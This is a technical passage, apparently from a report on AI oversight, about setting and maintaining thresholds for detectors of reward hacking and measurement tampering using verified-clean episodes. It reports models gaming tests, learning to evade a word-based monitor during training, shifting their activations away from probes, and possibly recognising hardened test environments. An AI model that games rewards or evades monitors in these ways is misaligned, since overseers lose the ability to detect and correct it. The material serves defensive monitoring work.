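*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents four datasets with a built-in mismatch between the trusted examples and the cases being judged. Measurement tampering means making several measurements of an outcome look good without achieving the outcome. Each dataset has a trusted set of easy cases, where the measurements always match the truth, and a wider untrusted set, where they sometimes don't.

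| Dataset | Question | Limits on the trusted set |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is a diamond object still in a list after a Python program runs? | Only programs built from 29 easy templates, while untrusted programs also use 76 hard ones |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in a story reach its profit target? | Only very simple stories, written from fewer kinds of prompt |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a condition that triggers certain edits? | Different conditions, and no edits that imitate the triggered ones |
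| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Only functions of four lines or fewer, without any incorrect ones that pass some tests |

The last row shows how restrictive a trusted set can get. A four-line function is easy to judge, and the researchers also dropped the short functions that could have fooled a test. The remaining functions are reliable because none of them are deceptive, but that also makes them a poor sample of the longer programs.

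The detection techniques had to separate real successes from fake ones in the untrusted set, where all the measurements looked good for both. On the diamond data, four techniques beat the simple baselines, and the better ones had AUCs of around 0.9. No technique beat the baselines on function correctness, but even a probe trained on the true answers did badly there, so that result is weak evidence about the techniques.

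The most troubling result came from the stories, where probes fitted to the trusted set had AUCs significantly below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. Roger and colleagues conclude that some feature separating fake from real successes points in the opposite direction to what a probe naturally learns from the simple stories. Perhaps a probe learns that thorough plans succeed, and then rates an elaborate fraud highly. Moving the threshold can't fix a reversed ranking, and adding more simple stories probably wouldn't either.

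The techniques that did better on the stories also used unlabelled untrusted cases. The best one trained a probe to recognise cases with contradictory measurements, on the theory that failed tampering produces such contradictions. Another trained a probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake successes would look stranger than real but difficult ones.

Both worked reasonably well when the trusted stories no longer had to be simple, and they completely solved an easier version of the dataset. That version allowed any trusted story without words such as "hack" or "fake", but it also removed several things that made the untrusted stories confusing, so the improvement can't be attributed to the wider trusted set alone.

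Researchers can also set a threshold using unlabelled cases. On the diamond data, the researchers fitted two bell curves to the detector's scores, one for real successes and one for fakes, and chose a threshold meant to miss 5% of the fakes. They missed 3.8% with one probe and 3.5% with another. The method needs enough tampering for the fakes' scores to form a visible group, and the researchers warn that scores from real data may form several groups.

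Later in 2023, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* connected the problem to OpenAI's work on training strong models with labels from weaker ones. It argues that tampering detection is more likely to work than weak-to-strong generalization in general. The benchmarks put no pressure on a model to evade the detector, whereas reinforcement learning might.

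### Easy questions, hard questions

Johnston and colleagues tested the same gap with their "quirky" language models, which follow a faulty rule when certain names appear in the prompt. The trusted questions came from the easiest quarter of each dataset, and the test questions came from the hardest quarter, with new names in the prompts. The table gives the highest AUC that any detector reached using only trusted examples.

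| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Population of a city | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.96 | 0.56 (faulty rule not learned) |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.95 | 0.58 (faulty rule not learned) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.64 | 0.57 (faulty rule not learned) |

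These figures are optimistic because they reflect the best detector for each task, chosen after the fact. Three of the low Llama scores aren't really detection failures, because the model never learned to behave differently for the two sets of names. It did learn to do so on the population and sentiment tasks, but detection was still poor.

In SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so a detector fitted to the easy questions was fitted to almost no normal "false" answers. In fuller results from EleutherAI, the research group that ran the project, one detector had an AUC of 0.08 on the SciQ questions where the correct answer and the faulty rule disagree. It gave the normal answer the higher suspicion score in 92% of pairs.

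The flip can't be the whole explanation. The population questions had the same flip, and detectors on Mistral handled them almost perfectly.

EleutherAI also plotted Mistral's activations for the population questions. In a middle layer, the strongest direction of variation separated normal answers from anomalous ones. The second strongest direction separated the easy trusted examples from normal answers to hard questions, possibly because it tracked the size of the city. A score based on distance from the trusted average can reflect both differences.

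AUC compares the hard cases only with each other, so a high AUC doesn't guarantee that a threshold set on the trusted examples will work on hard cases. Suppose trusted examples score between 0 and 1, normal hard cases between 3 and 4, and anomalous hard cases between 6 and 7. The AUC is 1.0, but a threshold set on the trusted examples flags every normal hard case. Adding a few dozen hard anchors would fix this.

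Unlabelled hard examples helped here too. On Mistral, the best average AUC rose from 0.87 with trusted examples alone to 0.94 with unlabelled test examples added. The best detector using the unlabelled examples reached an AUC of 0.98 on sentiment, compared with 0.69 for the best detector without them, but on SciQ the gain was only from 0.60 to 0.64. EleutherAI points out that the quirky models have a single faulty strategy per task, so its examples cluster together. An agent that uses many exploits, each of them rarely, would be harder to catch this way.

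### One threshold on six sources

The same difficulty appears with transcripts of actual reward hacking, not only with artificial triggers such as names in a prompt. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets into one benchmark and tested six inexpensive language models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. Each detector read a transcript and gave a probability of gaming from 0 to 100, and 50 or more counted as an alarm.

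At that common threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano, which gives higher scores to honest work.

Two of the six sources, MALT and TRACE, contain long conversations in which an agent uses tools. Of the five detectors that Quan and colleagues tested on all six sources, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two. The published totals and differences are detailed enough to work out approximate rates for each group of sources:

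| Detector | False alarms, other sources | False alarms, MALT and TRACE | Detection, other sources | Detection, MALT and TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 2% | 10% | 94% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2% | 1% | 94% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 3% | 91% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 4% | 84% | 55% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 42% | 7% | 88% | 73% |

Most of the lost accuracy comes from missed gaming. Only Qwen raises more false alarms on the multi-turn sources, about five times as many. Calibrating on the shorter sources would therefore leave Qwen raising too many alarms on the multi-turn ones and GPT-5 Nano raising far too few.

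Gemini's false-alarm rate on MALT and TRACE is only about 1%, so a team that can accept 5% could catch some of the missed gaming by lowering the threshold there. But Gemini's AUC also falls, from 0.978 to 0.902, and changing the threshold can't reverse that drop.

It isn't clear that length is the cause, because the two groups also differ in their tasks, their format and how people labelled them. Quan and colleagues also excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, which removed 153 of the 572 MALT examples and none from the other sources. The gap could well be wider on these long episodes, which are the ones that worry people most.

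A detector can rank episodes from a new source well and still need a new threshold. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model on five of the sources and tested it on the sixth, its AUC on one set of programming prompts rose from 0.977 to 0.982, but its accuracy at the fixed threshold fell from 93% to 83%.

Anchors also have to match the format of the episodes being judged. Removing the agent's reasoning from transcripts lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUC from 0.977 to 0.950, but raised the smaller Qwen model's from 0.779 to 0.849. A threshold set using anchors with reasoning may therefore be wrong for episodes without it. This could easily happen with MALT, where nearly all the confirmed-benign transcripts include reasoning and most of the presumed-benign ones don't.

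### Quotas, weights and separate thresholds

Suppose that 90% of a team's anchors come from easy tasks, but half of the clean episodes in training come from hard ones. Suppose also that clean scores follow a standard normal distribution on easy tasks and are 1 higher on hard tasks, and that gaming adds 2 in either group. The team wants a 5% false-alarm rate. With enough anchors to make sampling error negligible, the options compare as follows.

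| Method | False alarms, easy | False alarms, hard | False alarms overall | Gaming caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the anchors as they are | 3% | 20% | 12% | 72% |
| Match the current mix | 1% | 9% | 5% | 56% |
| Separate thresholds | 5% | 5% | 5% | 64% |

Using the anchors without adjustment gives more than twice the intended false-alarm rate on the episodes being judged. This can't be detected from the anchors' own scores, because exactly 5% of them lie above the threshold, which is the intended share.

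The simplest way to match the current mix is to set quotas. If current episodes are split evenly between easy and hard tasks, a team that can certify 300 anchors should choose 150 of each, rather than 270 easy ones and 30 hard ones. Quotas can also cover task type, length and programming language. The team should define the groups by properties of the task, because those of the transcript may depend on whether the agent gamed.

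If the anchors already exist, the team can reweight them instead. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended conformal p-values to this case. Each anchor gets a weight *w*, the likelihood ratio, which is how common its kind of episode is among the episodes under judgement divided by how common it is among the anchors. The p-value of a new episode becomes

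*p* = (total weight of the anchors scoring at least as high + *w*<sub>new</sub>) / (total weight of all anchors + *w*<sub>new</sub>).

If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. In the example, an easy anchor gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a hard one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 270 easy anchors and the 30 hard ones then have the same total weight, 150 each.

Reweighting reduces precision, because 30 episodes carry half the total weight. A common measure of the effective number of anchors is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 300²/833, or 108. Selecting 150 anchors from each group would give the same threshold on average and keep the effective number at 300.

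The weights also limit how small a p-value can get. A hard episode that scores above every anchor has a *p* of 5/305, or 1.6%, so it can raise an alarm at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

The method guarantees the false-alarm rate only on average, and only if the weights are right. The weights should match the mix of clean episodes, which the team can't observe directly. Suppose half of all episodes are hard, and half of the hard ones but none of the easy ones involve gaming. Then only a third of the clean episodes are hard. Weights based on all episodes would give the hard anchors too much influence, which in this example would set the threshold too high, so the detector would miss more gaming.

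Separate thresholds avoid this problem because neither depends on the mix. In the example, they also catch more gaming (64% compared with 56%) with the same number of false alarms. A single threshold has to be high enough for the hard tasks, so it misses a lot of gaming on the easy ones.

However, each group needs enough anchors of its own. It takes 59 anchors to be 95% confident in a 5% limit, so 30 hard anchors are too few. Ten task types at two levels of difficulty make 20 groups, which need 1,180 anchors in total. Even then, about one of the 20 limits would probably fail, since each has up to a 5% chance of failing. Being 95% confident in all 20 at once would take 117 anchors per group, or 2,340 in total. A few broad groups, chosen where clean scores differ most, are more realistic.

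### Kinds of work with no anchors

None of these methods works for a kind of episode that has no anchors. The likelihood ratio divides by zero, and there are no anchor scores from which to set a separate threshold. If someone replaces the undefined ratio with a very large weight, the new episode's p-value approaches 1 and the detector never flags it.

The missing group also limits what the team can say about the rest. Let *u* be the share of clean episodes that no anchor represents, and let *a* be the false-alarm rate on the others. The overall false-alarm rate could be as high as

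(1 − *u*)*a* + *u*.

If *a* is 5%, this comes to 14.5% when *u* is 10% and 52.5% when *u* is 50%, as it would be in the example with no hard anchors. The true rate may be much lower, but easy anchors can't be used to show that.

A group that looks well covered can also have gaps. Reviewers may certify only the hard episodes they can follow. Suppose the clean hard episodes they leave uncertified score 1 point higher than the certified ones. The separate threshold for hard tasks would then flag 26% of them, although it flags only 5% of the hard anchors. Reweighting by difficulty can't correct this, because the certified and uncertified episodes have the same difficulty.

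A team can at least measure the gap by choosing episodes at random before finding out how easy they are to certify. It might draw 60 hard episodes, try as hard as it can to certify each one, and record those it can't settle. Replacing them with easier episodes would hide the gap. If 12 remain unsettled and the other 48 are clean, up to 20% of clean hard episodes may have no representative among the anchors. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it could wrongly flag up to about 24% of all clean hard episodes.

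Unsettled episodes are also the ones people should spend their time reading. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, which concerns tests for scheming by AI agents, finds that cheap automatic measures make errors that don't average out and that show up only when someone reads the transcripts. When a kind of work has no anchors, a detector's score can help people decide which episodes to read first, but its false-alarm rate on that work is unknown.

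### Agents that recognise a hardened environment

Long episodes are hard to certify, but environments with their exploits removed can supply honest work on long tasks without anyone reading all of it. Using these episodes as anchors assumes that honest work looks the same in a hardened environment as in a normal one. That may be false if the agent can tell the two apart. It might notice unusual file permissions, or a grading program that it can't read, and behave honestly because it expects an exploit to fail.

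Episodes in which the agent thinks cheating is pointless are still clean, so they don't contaminate the anchor set. But the agent may behave differently in them, for example by writing about being tested or checking its work more carefully than usual. Honest episodes in normal environments could then score higher or lower than the anchors.

If all the anchors come from a hardened environment and all the episodes being judged come from elsewhere, a detector fitted to the anchors may also learn to recognise the environment instead of the gaming. The earliest quirky models had a similar flaw, because every normal prompt used the name Alice and every anomalous one used Bob. A detector could get a perfect score by recognising the name, and detectors averaged an AUC of 0.95. When the researchers switched to a variety of names, with different ones for fitting and testing, detection became harder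 on most tasks, and often much harder.

The best precaution is to put the hardening where the agent can't see it, such as in the separate container that runs the tests. The team can also use the same file layout, instructions and error messages in both environments. Some differences may remain, because the agent can learn about the verifier from the rewards it gets.

To test whether a threshold set on the hardened anchors also suits the normal environment, reviewers can read normal episodes on the same kinds of task and certify some as clean. As before, 59 certified episodes from different tasks support a 5% limit if the detector flags none of them. If it flags many, the threshold is too low for normal work. If the normal episodes mostly score far below the anchors, the threshold is too high. Long episodes are as hard to certify here as elsewhere, but reviewers need only enough of them to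 check the threshold.

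## Keeping anchors valid while the model trains

An anchor set comes from one version of a model, and reinforcement learning keeps changing that model. A transcript that was clean at step 0 is still clean at step 300, but a threshold based on it may be wrong by then.

### Three kinds of change

The style of a model's honest solutions may change as it trains. They may get longer or include more test code, for example, and their suspicion scores change too. Jiang and colleagues saw this with two detectors that use only simple features of the finished code, such as whether it contains the expected outputs. The detectors scored 7% and 3% of honest stored episodes above 0.5, compared with 17% and 9% of honest passing solutions from models well into training.

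Gaming can change form during training. When Wong and colleagues penalised episodes that a language-model judge flagged, the model began adding more text that made its gaming look innocent. It added explanations after its code in 5% of gaming episodes in unmonitored runs and 29% in monitored ones. In the three runs they examined most closely, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs, so keeping a separate judge out of training only partly protects against this problem.

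A probe's inputs can change even when the text doesn't, because it reads activations, which depend on the model's weights. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, froze the probes and then fine-tuned the models. The probes detected content such as harmful requests and private data, not gaming. Depending on the type of fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of the cases lost at least 0.05 AUC, and about 14% ended below 0.70. New probes trained on the changed activations recovered nearly all of the loss, so the information was still there, but the old probes no longer extracted it correctly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a faster decline, with probes close to chance within 1,500 further training steps.

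Reinforcement learning doesn't always shift the directions that represent concepts in a model's activations. *From Rebound to Remedy* compared these directions for three concepts before and after training. The cosine similarity was at least 0.99, where 1 means identical, whether or not the model had been able to game its reward.

A fixed anchor set can reveal only changes in the detector's inputs. If the team runs the stored transcripts through the current model and the scores differ from the old ones, the model's internals must have changed, because the text is the same. The set can't show how the detector scores new honest work or new gaming, because it contains neither. If the detector reads only text, the stored anchors get the same scores at every step, so rescoring them reveals nothing.

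A stable score on stored examples can be misleading. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026), an image generator trained on scores from its own image-understanding network. When that network was frozen, its AUC on a stored set of good and bad examples stayed at 0.812 throughout training, but the network's rank correlation with an outside panel of scoring models fell from 0.76 to 0.18 on the generator's current pictures. When the network shared weights with the generator and changed with it, a drop in AUC to 0.630 on the stored examples did reveal a problem.

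### Training against a detector

Jiang and colleagues tested how detectors hold up when a model trains against them. They trained Qwen3-8B for 120 steps, with eight attempts at one programming problem per step. The test file was read-only, and the prompt allowed hard-coded answers, which probably made gaming more common. The reward was

*R* − *λψ*,

where *R* is 1 if the solution passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, *ψ* is the detector's score from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Every 20 steps, the model attempted 60 other problems and GPT-5.4 judged the solutions that passed.

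Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions involved gaming, and 5–8% of all attempts passed honestly. With an activation-based detector and *λ* at 2 or 10, gaming fell to 1–5% of passing solutions, and honest passes rose to 27–32% of all attempts.

A weak penalty reduced gaming much less. With *λ* at 0.5, 81% of passing solutions still involved gaming, although the detector recognised it well. Gaming solutions that passed had an average detector score of 0.88, so they still received an average reward of 0.56, compared with about −0.08 for failed attempts.

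Jiang and colleagues also used a detector based on which words and word pairs appear in the code. With *λ* at 10, its AUC on the model's own passing episodes fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240. The model had mostly stopped writing comments in its gaming solutions, and the detector scored 339 of the 344 solutions below 0.5. Gaming was back to 46% of passing episodes. An activation-based detector that had no role in these runs flagged 96% of the same gaming solutions. Most of the gaming solutions came from a few runs, so the AUC of 0.14 is uncertain (95% interval 0.08 to 0.78).

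When the penalty came from detectors that read the model's activations as it wrote the code, their AUC on the model's passing episodes was at least 0.89 in every period reported, up to step 360. Another probe read the activations after the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and a fixed answer of "Yes". When only its scores above 0.5 counted towards the penalty, its AUC was 0.78 over steps 241 to 360. Activations held up better than word patterns here, but training against them isn't always safe. In Wong and colleagues' runs, the model first wrote gaming solutions that the probe already scored low, and later its activations shifted so that the same text got lower scores. The activations also shifted in runs where gaming never took over, so a low gaming rate is no evidence that a probe still works.

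Clean anchors would not have exposed the word-based detector's failure. Its scores for stored transcripts couldn't change, and fresh honest episodes would have shown only its false-alarm rate. At an AUC of 0.14, it scored honest work higher than gaming in 86% of pairs, which no threshold can fix. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that penalising only the gaming a monitor can detect can leave a model gaming in ways the monitor can't detect.

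Penalties on honest work can change the honest episodes too. Late in the 120-step runs with *λ* at 10, when the truthfulness probe's full score was counted, its penalty on honest passing solutions averaged 2 points, twice the reward for passing. By step 360, 90% of attempts contained no solution at all. An anchor set from the start of those runs would have looked nothing like the model's later non-gaming episodes. A version of the probe trained on corrected labels did not cause this collapse.

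### Four ways to maintain the anchors

A team can keep its original anchors, run the stored transcripts through the current model, collect new episodes in hardened environments, or verify a fresh sample from training. The table shows which changes each option accounts for.

| Policy | New honest style | New internal states | New forms of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original anchors | No | No | No |
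| Re-run stored transcripts | No | Yes | No |
| Collect episodes in hardened environments | Mostly | Yes | Only attempts that a reviewer finds |
| Verify a fresh sample from training | Yes | Yes | Those that a reviewer finds |

Keeping the original anchors means keeping their transcripts, scores and threshold. The clean labels remain valid unless someone discovers an exploit that the original check missed. The scores also remain valid if the detector reads only text and nobody has updated it. If the detector reads activations, the stored scores describe the old model. The team can keep a frozen copy of the original model and have it read the current model's transcripts, so that the detector always gets its inputs from the same network. This takes an extra pass through a model for each episode and ignores the current model's activations. With or without the frozen copy, the team has to check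 whether new honest episodes score like the old ones.

Re-running stored transcripts works as follows:

1. Feed each transcript into the current model without letting it write anything new, and record the activations.
2. Score these activations with the detector.
3. Set the threshold again from the new scores, using the same rule as before.

This corrects the threshold if the scores of clean episodes have shifted, but it doesn't help if the detector has become worse at telling gaming from honest work. The team should therefore also re-run some stored gaming episodes, and repair the detector if its ranking has worsened.

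Repairing the probe may not need new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although regaining half of the lost AUC or rising above 0.70 was enough to count as repaired. The threshold would still need resetting.

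With labelled texts, the team can retrain the probe instead. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training that directly pushed a model's activations to the harmless side of a probe. When the probe was frozen, the activations crossed over but the harmful behaviour remained. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, running the same 1,500 labelled texts through the current model each time, the behaviour improved and new probes could still detect harmful content. Old transcripts can therefore keep a detector up to date with a model's internals for some time.

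Stored transcripts are still the old model's writing, though, and the current model may process text differently if it would never have written it. Jiang and colleagues ran 319 passing solutions through 71 trained models and compared each model's average difference between gaming and honest solutions with that of the original model. The cosine similarity was 0.95 over the code itself, but only 0.61 at the answer to the question about truthfulness. How well stored transcripts work may therefore depend on which tokens the detector uses, although the 0.95 figure averages over hundreds of tokens and the 0.61 figure uses only one.

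Collecting new episodes in hardened environments updates both the text and the activations. The team runs the current model on tasks whose known exploits have been removed, and doesn't train on the results. Reviewers check the episodes for exploit attempts before the team uses the scores to set a threshold. Running a second environment during training is practical. Ward and colleagues did so for a different purpose, training a model on ordinary programming problems without exploits alongside an environment that had them.

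The current model may be better at breaking these environments than the models that helped harden them, so the team has to attack them again with the current model. The share of gaming among rewarded episodes also rises as attempts become more common. In the earlier example of a hardened environment, where 10% of episodes contained an attempt, gaming made up about 1.4% of rewarded episodes. If attempts rise to 80% of episodes, gaming makes up 35%, even though the environment is no weaker.

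A fresh sample of training episodes reflects the current model and tasks. As before, the team should draw the episodes at random and record any that nobody can classify as clean or gaming. The team can use any gaming it finds to check how well the detector catches the current model's gaming.

This option also gets harder as gaming spreads. If 80% of episodes are gaming, reviewers have to read about 295 to find 59 clean ones. If they miss 10% of the gaming, 29% of the episodes they approve will be gaming. With the same miss rate, that share would be only 0.6% if gaming made up 6% of the sample. By the end of the Qwen3-4B run, 93% of episodes involved the exploit. Refreshing an anchor set therefore works much better while gaming is still rare.

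### Refreshing with episodes the detector has passed

Episodes can't be used to check the detector if they count as "clean" only because it gave them low scores. This is the problem with the easiest way to refresh the anchor set, which is to run the detector on current episodes and keep the ones it doesn't flag.

Suppose a model develops an exploit that the detector scores exactly like honest work. The exploit makes up 2% of episodes at the first refresh, 10% at the second and 40% at the third. Each time, the team discards the flagged episodes, keeps the rest as anchors and resets the threshold to flag 5% of them.

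| | Gaming among the anchors | False-alarm rate on the anchors | True false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| First refresh | 2% | 5% | 9.8% |
| Second refresh | 10% | 5% | 14.3% |
| Third refresh | 40% | 5% | 18.5% |

The false-alarm rate rises because each refresh discards the highest-scoring honest episodes. The original threshold passes the lowest 95% of honest scores. The refreshed threshold flags 5% of those, which leaves 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the detector now flags 9.75% of honest work. The next two refreshes raise the rate further in the same way.

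Meanwhile, the exploit goes into the anchor set unnoticed. After the third refresh, the detector flags 18.5% of both honest and gaming episodes, so its alarms don't help distinguish them. The false-alarm rate measured on the anchors is still exactly 5%, as it would be after any number of refreshes. If the team also trains an anomaly detector on these anchors, two in five of its examples of normal behaviour will be gaming.

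Chen and Pan measured a similar decline in their image generator. They trained it for five rounds of 2,000 steps, and between rounds they updated the scoring network on current pictures that the network had labelled itself. Each update temporarily brought the network's scores closer to the outside panel's, but the peak rank correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds. To counter this, they froze the network after a short warm-up and sent some of the pictures to outside scorers. On two benchmarks, sending one picture in 16 gave better results than sending every picture.

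### When to refresh

If honest episodes start to score higher on the detector, the team may mistake false alarms for gaming. If the false-alarm rate rose unnoticed from 1% to 5%, at least 4% of episodes would appear to be gaming, even if none were.

To detect such a rise, the team can verify fresh episodes at regular intervals and count how many clean ones score above the old threshold. A test with a fixed sample size needs 132 fresh anchors, and the team should refresh its anchor set if at least four of them exceed the threshold. This test catches a rise from 1% to 5% about 90% of the time, and gives a false warning about 4.5% of the time if the rate is still 1%. If the team repeats the test with new samples at ten checkpoints, the chance of at least one false warning is more than one in three.

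A sequential test avoids this problem because the team can look at the result after every episode. The team starts with a total of 1. Whenever a fresh clean episode scores above the old threshold, they multiply the total by 5 (0.05/0.01). Otherwise, they multiply it by about 0.96 (0.95/0.99). They refresh the anchors if the total reaches 20.

If the false-alarm rate is still 1%, the total behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, since 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96 is 1. Someone who starts a fair game with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance of a false warning is therefore at most 5%, however long the test runs. In practice, the team only has to count:

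| False alarms needed for a warning | Among the first | Chance of a warning by then if the rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 fresh anchors | 4% |
| 3 | 47 | 42% |
| 4 | 87 | 67% |
| 5 | 127 | 80% |

Each further false alarm extends the limit by about 40 anchors. If the rate has risen to 5%, half of all tests give a warning within 66 fresh anchors, and the average is just under 90. Smaller changes take much longer to detect, and a test designed to detect a rise from 1% to 2% needs more than 750 fresh anchors on average.

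*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) developed this kind of monitoring for models already in use. Its tests warn only if a chosen error rate has risen, because many changes in the data are harmless. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) extends this to cases where the correct answers are unknown. That is less useful here, because without verification a team can't tell whether extra alarms are false alarms or gaming.

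The sequential test reacts slowly to a change if it has already been running for a long time. After 100 fresh anchors without a false alarm, the total has fallen to 0.016, and it takes about 100 more to return to 1. The team can restart the total at 1 from time to time, but each restart carries a further chance of a false warning, up to 5%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) addresses changes that begin at an unknown time.

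The team also has to verify episodes fast enough. With ten fresh anchors every 20 steps, a test that needs nearly 90 anchors on average takes almost 180 steps, while the exploit in an early version of Wong and colleagues' environment appeared after 80 to 100 steps. The fresh anchors should come from different tasks, for the same reason as the original ones. The test also depends on the old threshold having had a true false-alarm rate of 1% or less.

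If honest scores fall, the threshold will be too high and let more gaming through. Counting false alarms can't reveal this drop, but the team can check for it by comparing the fresh anchors' scores with the old anchors' median. If nothing has changed, there is only about a 2% chance that 15 or more of 20 fresh anchors score below the old median.

When either check gives a warning, re-running the old anchors through the current model helps find the cause. If their scores have moved in the same direction, the model's internals have probably changed, and resetting the threshold or realigning the probe may be enough. If their scores haven't changed, honest work has changed and the team needs new anchors.

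### Predicting when gaming will take over

Verified-clean episodes are easiest to collect before gaming spreads, so it would help to know when it will spread. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the onset of gaming, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the episodes involve gaming.

SimHack is a small simulator that doesn't run the language model. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, gaming or something else. At every simulated step, it draws outcomes for the problems in the batch, then updates the probabilities for all problems, because gaming that earns reward on one problem makes gaming more likely on others. It estimates the size of these effects from a few real training runs. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible steps at which gaming could begin.

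In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the onset for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight training recipes. The recipes differed in learning rate, problem order and the number of attempts per problem. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67.

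The 11.3% figure slightly understates the error. For the recipe with the lowest learning rate, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because gaming usually didn't reach half of the episodes before training ended. The average error on the other seven recipes is 12.9%.

The simulator saves computing time only when a team compares several recipes, because the ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while one run of the larger model took 49. The full dataset of 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

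The initial gaming rate alone did not predict the onset, and some models that gamed more before training took longer to reach 50%. The onset tended to come earlier when models made more attempts per problem or started with the easiest problems. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that earlier fine-tuning also matters. Only two of eight models learned to game during reinforcement learning alone. After fine-tuning on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed gaming, all the models began reinforcement learning with almost no gaming but learned it within 100 steps. A team therefore can't safely reuse a refresh schedule from another run just because both models show little gaming at the start.

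It is already late to collect new anchors when half of all episodes are gaming. The step by which 20% of simulated runs have reached the onset is a more useful guide, and a large refresh should come well before it. SimHack predicts this step about as accurately as five real runs do.

All of these predictions need reference runs in the same environment, with problems from the same collection and labels that identify the gaming. Deng and colleagues studied two known exploits that a program could recognise. If the model finds an exploit that nobody has labelled, SimHack can't predict when it will spread.

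## What clean episodes cost

The cost of an anchor depends on the price of checking an episode and on how many checked episodes turn out to be clean. If a check costs *c* and a share *y* of the checked episodes prove clean, each anchor costs *c*/*y*. For a set of *n* anchors that a team collects *r* times, the total is

total = *r* × (*nc*/*y* + *e*),

where *e* is the cost of preparing the environments each time. Preparation that lasts for the whole run counts only once.

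### Yield and reading time

The share *y*, or yield, falls as gaming becomes more common. If 85% of passing episodes involve gaming, which is typical of the unpenalised runs in the previous section, a team has to check about 393 passing episodes to find 59 clean ones. If 6% involve gaming, it has to check only about 63. The table shows the cost of both cases at $100 an hour.

| Reading time per transcript | 59 anchors when 6% is gaming | 59 anchors when 85% is gaming |
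|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $1,050 | $6,550 |
| 30 minutes | $3,150 | $19,650 |
| 2 hours | $12,600 | $78,600 |

The hourly rate comes from METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an advertisement that also offered bonuses to engineers for attempting tasks as a human baseline. People who grade model output on general questions earn less. Mercor's recruitment listing, *Generalist for Environments Projects*, offers $40 to $70 an hour for most contracts, but a generalist may not recognise a subtle exploit in code.

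Yields can differ greatly even between models from one developer. For *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) had model judges examine 3,810 passing episodes from five benchmarks. On the first version of SWE-bench Pro, they confirmed gaming on 73% of the passed tasks they compared for Claude Fable 5, and on 11% for its successor, Fable 5.1. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6 Astra were 68% and zero. At those rates, finding 59 anchors would take 223 checks for Fable 5 and 67 for Fable 5.1. These estimates are rough because a task counted as gamed if any passing attempt at it was gamed, and the models didn't all run under the same conditions.

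Most of the drop came from a single exploit, in which the agent looks up the fix in the code repository's history. Blocking one such exploit can therefore raise the yield a lot at very little cost. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks.

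Having a second person check each episode doubles the work and may add little. Two members of Luo's team independently labelled 39 episodes and disagreed about whether the pass was legitimate in five of them. The same person was stricter each time, so requiring both to approve would have given the same anchors as using the stricter person's labels alone.

Reading anchors can still cost much less than reading alarms. Lowering the limit on the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% takes 299 anchors instead of 59, which costs about $12,800 more at 30 minutes each and a 94% yield. With thresholds set at the highest anchor score, the larger set avoids an average of about 1,330 false alarms per 100,000 clean episodes. That saves about $67,000 if people read every alarm, but the higher threshold also misses more gaming.

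### What checks have cost so far

The best published figure for human work comes from the repair of SWE-bench Pro, on which 23 engineers spent 404 hours, or about $40,000 at METR's rate. Dan and colleagues describe those hours as the time spent judging problems flagged in 200 tasks. That is about two hours per task, including the 45 tasks where the flag turned out to be wrong. Dividing the hours by the 480 tasks repaired or retired gives 50 minutes per task, which is probably too low.

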